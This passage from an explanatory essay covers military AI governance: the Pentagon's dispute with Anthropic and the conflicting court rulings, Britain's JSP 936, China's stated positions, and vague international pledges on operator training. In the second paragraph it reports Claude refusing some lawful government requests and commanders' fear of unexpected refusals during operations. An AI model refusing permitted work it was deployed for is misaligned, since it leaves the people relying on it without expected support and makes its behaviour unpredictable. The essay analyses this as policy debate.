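The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested whether a company can set safety limits on military AI against its customer's wishes. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that today's best models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. In his January strategy, however, Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

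The word "lawful" leaves the Pentagon a great deal of freedom because no American law bans fully autonomous weapons. The directive that governs them is the Pentagon's own policy, which it can rewrite at any time. A company that accepts these terms gives up its contractual say over such weapons.

In February 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that fully supports neither side, explains the Pentagon's reasoning. Claude had refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted material describing violence. Officials feared that it might also refuse a lawful task during an operation. Their concern was reasonable, since commanders need to know beforehand what a program they rely on will do, and a refusal at the wrong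 moment can cost lives. But commanders can plan around clear contractual limits much more easily than around unexpected refusals.

Two courts then ruled differently on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, each under a different law. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the designation under a law that defines a supply-chain risk as an adversary who may sabotage or subvert government systems. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The law in that case covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a technology.

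ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what the company does and not on why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant. The Pentagon may now remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other parts of the government may still buy it. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

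Anthropic could therefore limit what it sold but could not control what the Pentagon did. GenAI.mil offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, so a customer who dislikes one supplier's limits can turn to another. Competition thus favored suppliers with fewer restrictions, much as believers in technological inevitability would predict, but officials made the choice and could have decided otherwise. Several suppliers insisting on the same limit would have had more influence than one. Congress could also settle the matter by changing either law or by passing a new one that limits autonomous weapons.

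Another rule about suppliers in the June memorandum could make accidents less likely. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially change or disable an AI system their staff depend on. An unannounced update could make earlier tests worthless, and users would not know to be more careful.

### Britain and China

In November 2024 Britain's defence ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It requires each main part of the ministry to have a senior officer responsible for AI safety and ethics, and teams to assess and manage a system's risks throughout its life. Britain also wants speed, and its defence review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would link sensors, commanders and weapons. As in the United States, the ministry's practice has lagged behind its documents. In January 2025 the House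 of Commons Defence Committee found a gap between the ministry's rhetoric about AI and its actions.

The June memorandum accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It cites no evidence, and what China has published is mixed. In a 2021 position paper, China said that people should keep control of weapons and that states should avoid immature technology that could do serious harm. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

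However, Chinese officials have defined the autonomous weapons that concern them narrowly, which leaves China plenty of freedom to develop others. In 2018 they described these weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody could switch off and that attacked indiscriminately. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would lose very little by giving it up.

Chinese specialists seem to worry about unreliable AI. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI, written mostly by people in the armed forces and defence industry, and found that the writers seriously doubted whether they could trust the technology. But the articles do not show how many hours Chinese officers spend learning to check AI output or how often projects go ahead without proper tests, and China publishes nothing like the GAO review.

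That silence affects American choices too, as in the assurance game. If American officials believe that China has no human oversight, they will see little reason to accept slower weapons. If they are wrong, the United States needlessly gives up some of its checks and gives Chinese officials a reason to do the same.

### International promises about training

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They agreed that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration also calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. It is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

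China and Russia do take part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which work by consensus. In 2023 the experts in those talks agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and area of operation, and give its operators appropriate training and instructions. The agreement is wider than the American declaration but vaguer, and it covers weapons rather than chatbots and other decision-support systems. Governments have also become less willing to endorse such commitments. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the joint statement, and the United States and China did not.

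Training is unusually easy to promise because it gives a rival no advantage and requires no inspection of secret software. But the promises in these agreements are too vague to be worth much. They specify no number of hours and require no test, so a state could plausibly claim to have met them with a 45-minute video. Governments could report how long their courses last, what share of users has taken them, and whether users practise spotting planted errors. They would be more reluctant to publish how many of those errors users caught, because that figure would be very useful to an enemy planning a deception. Allies who rely on each other's intelligence could share the figure privately.
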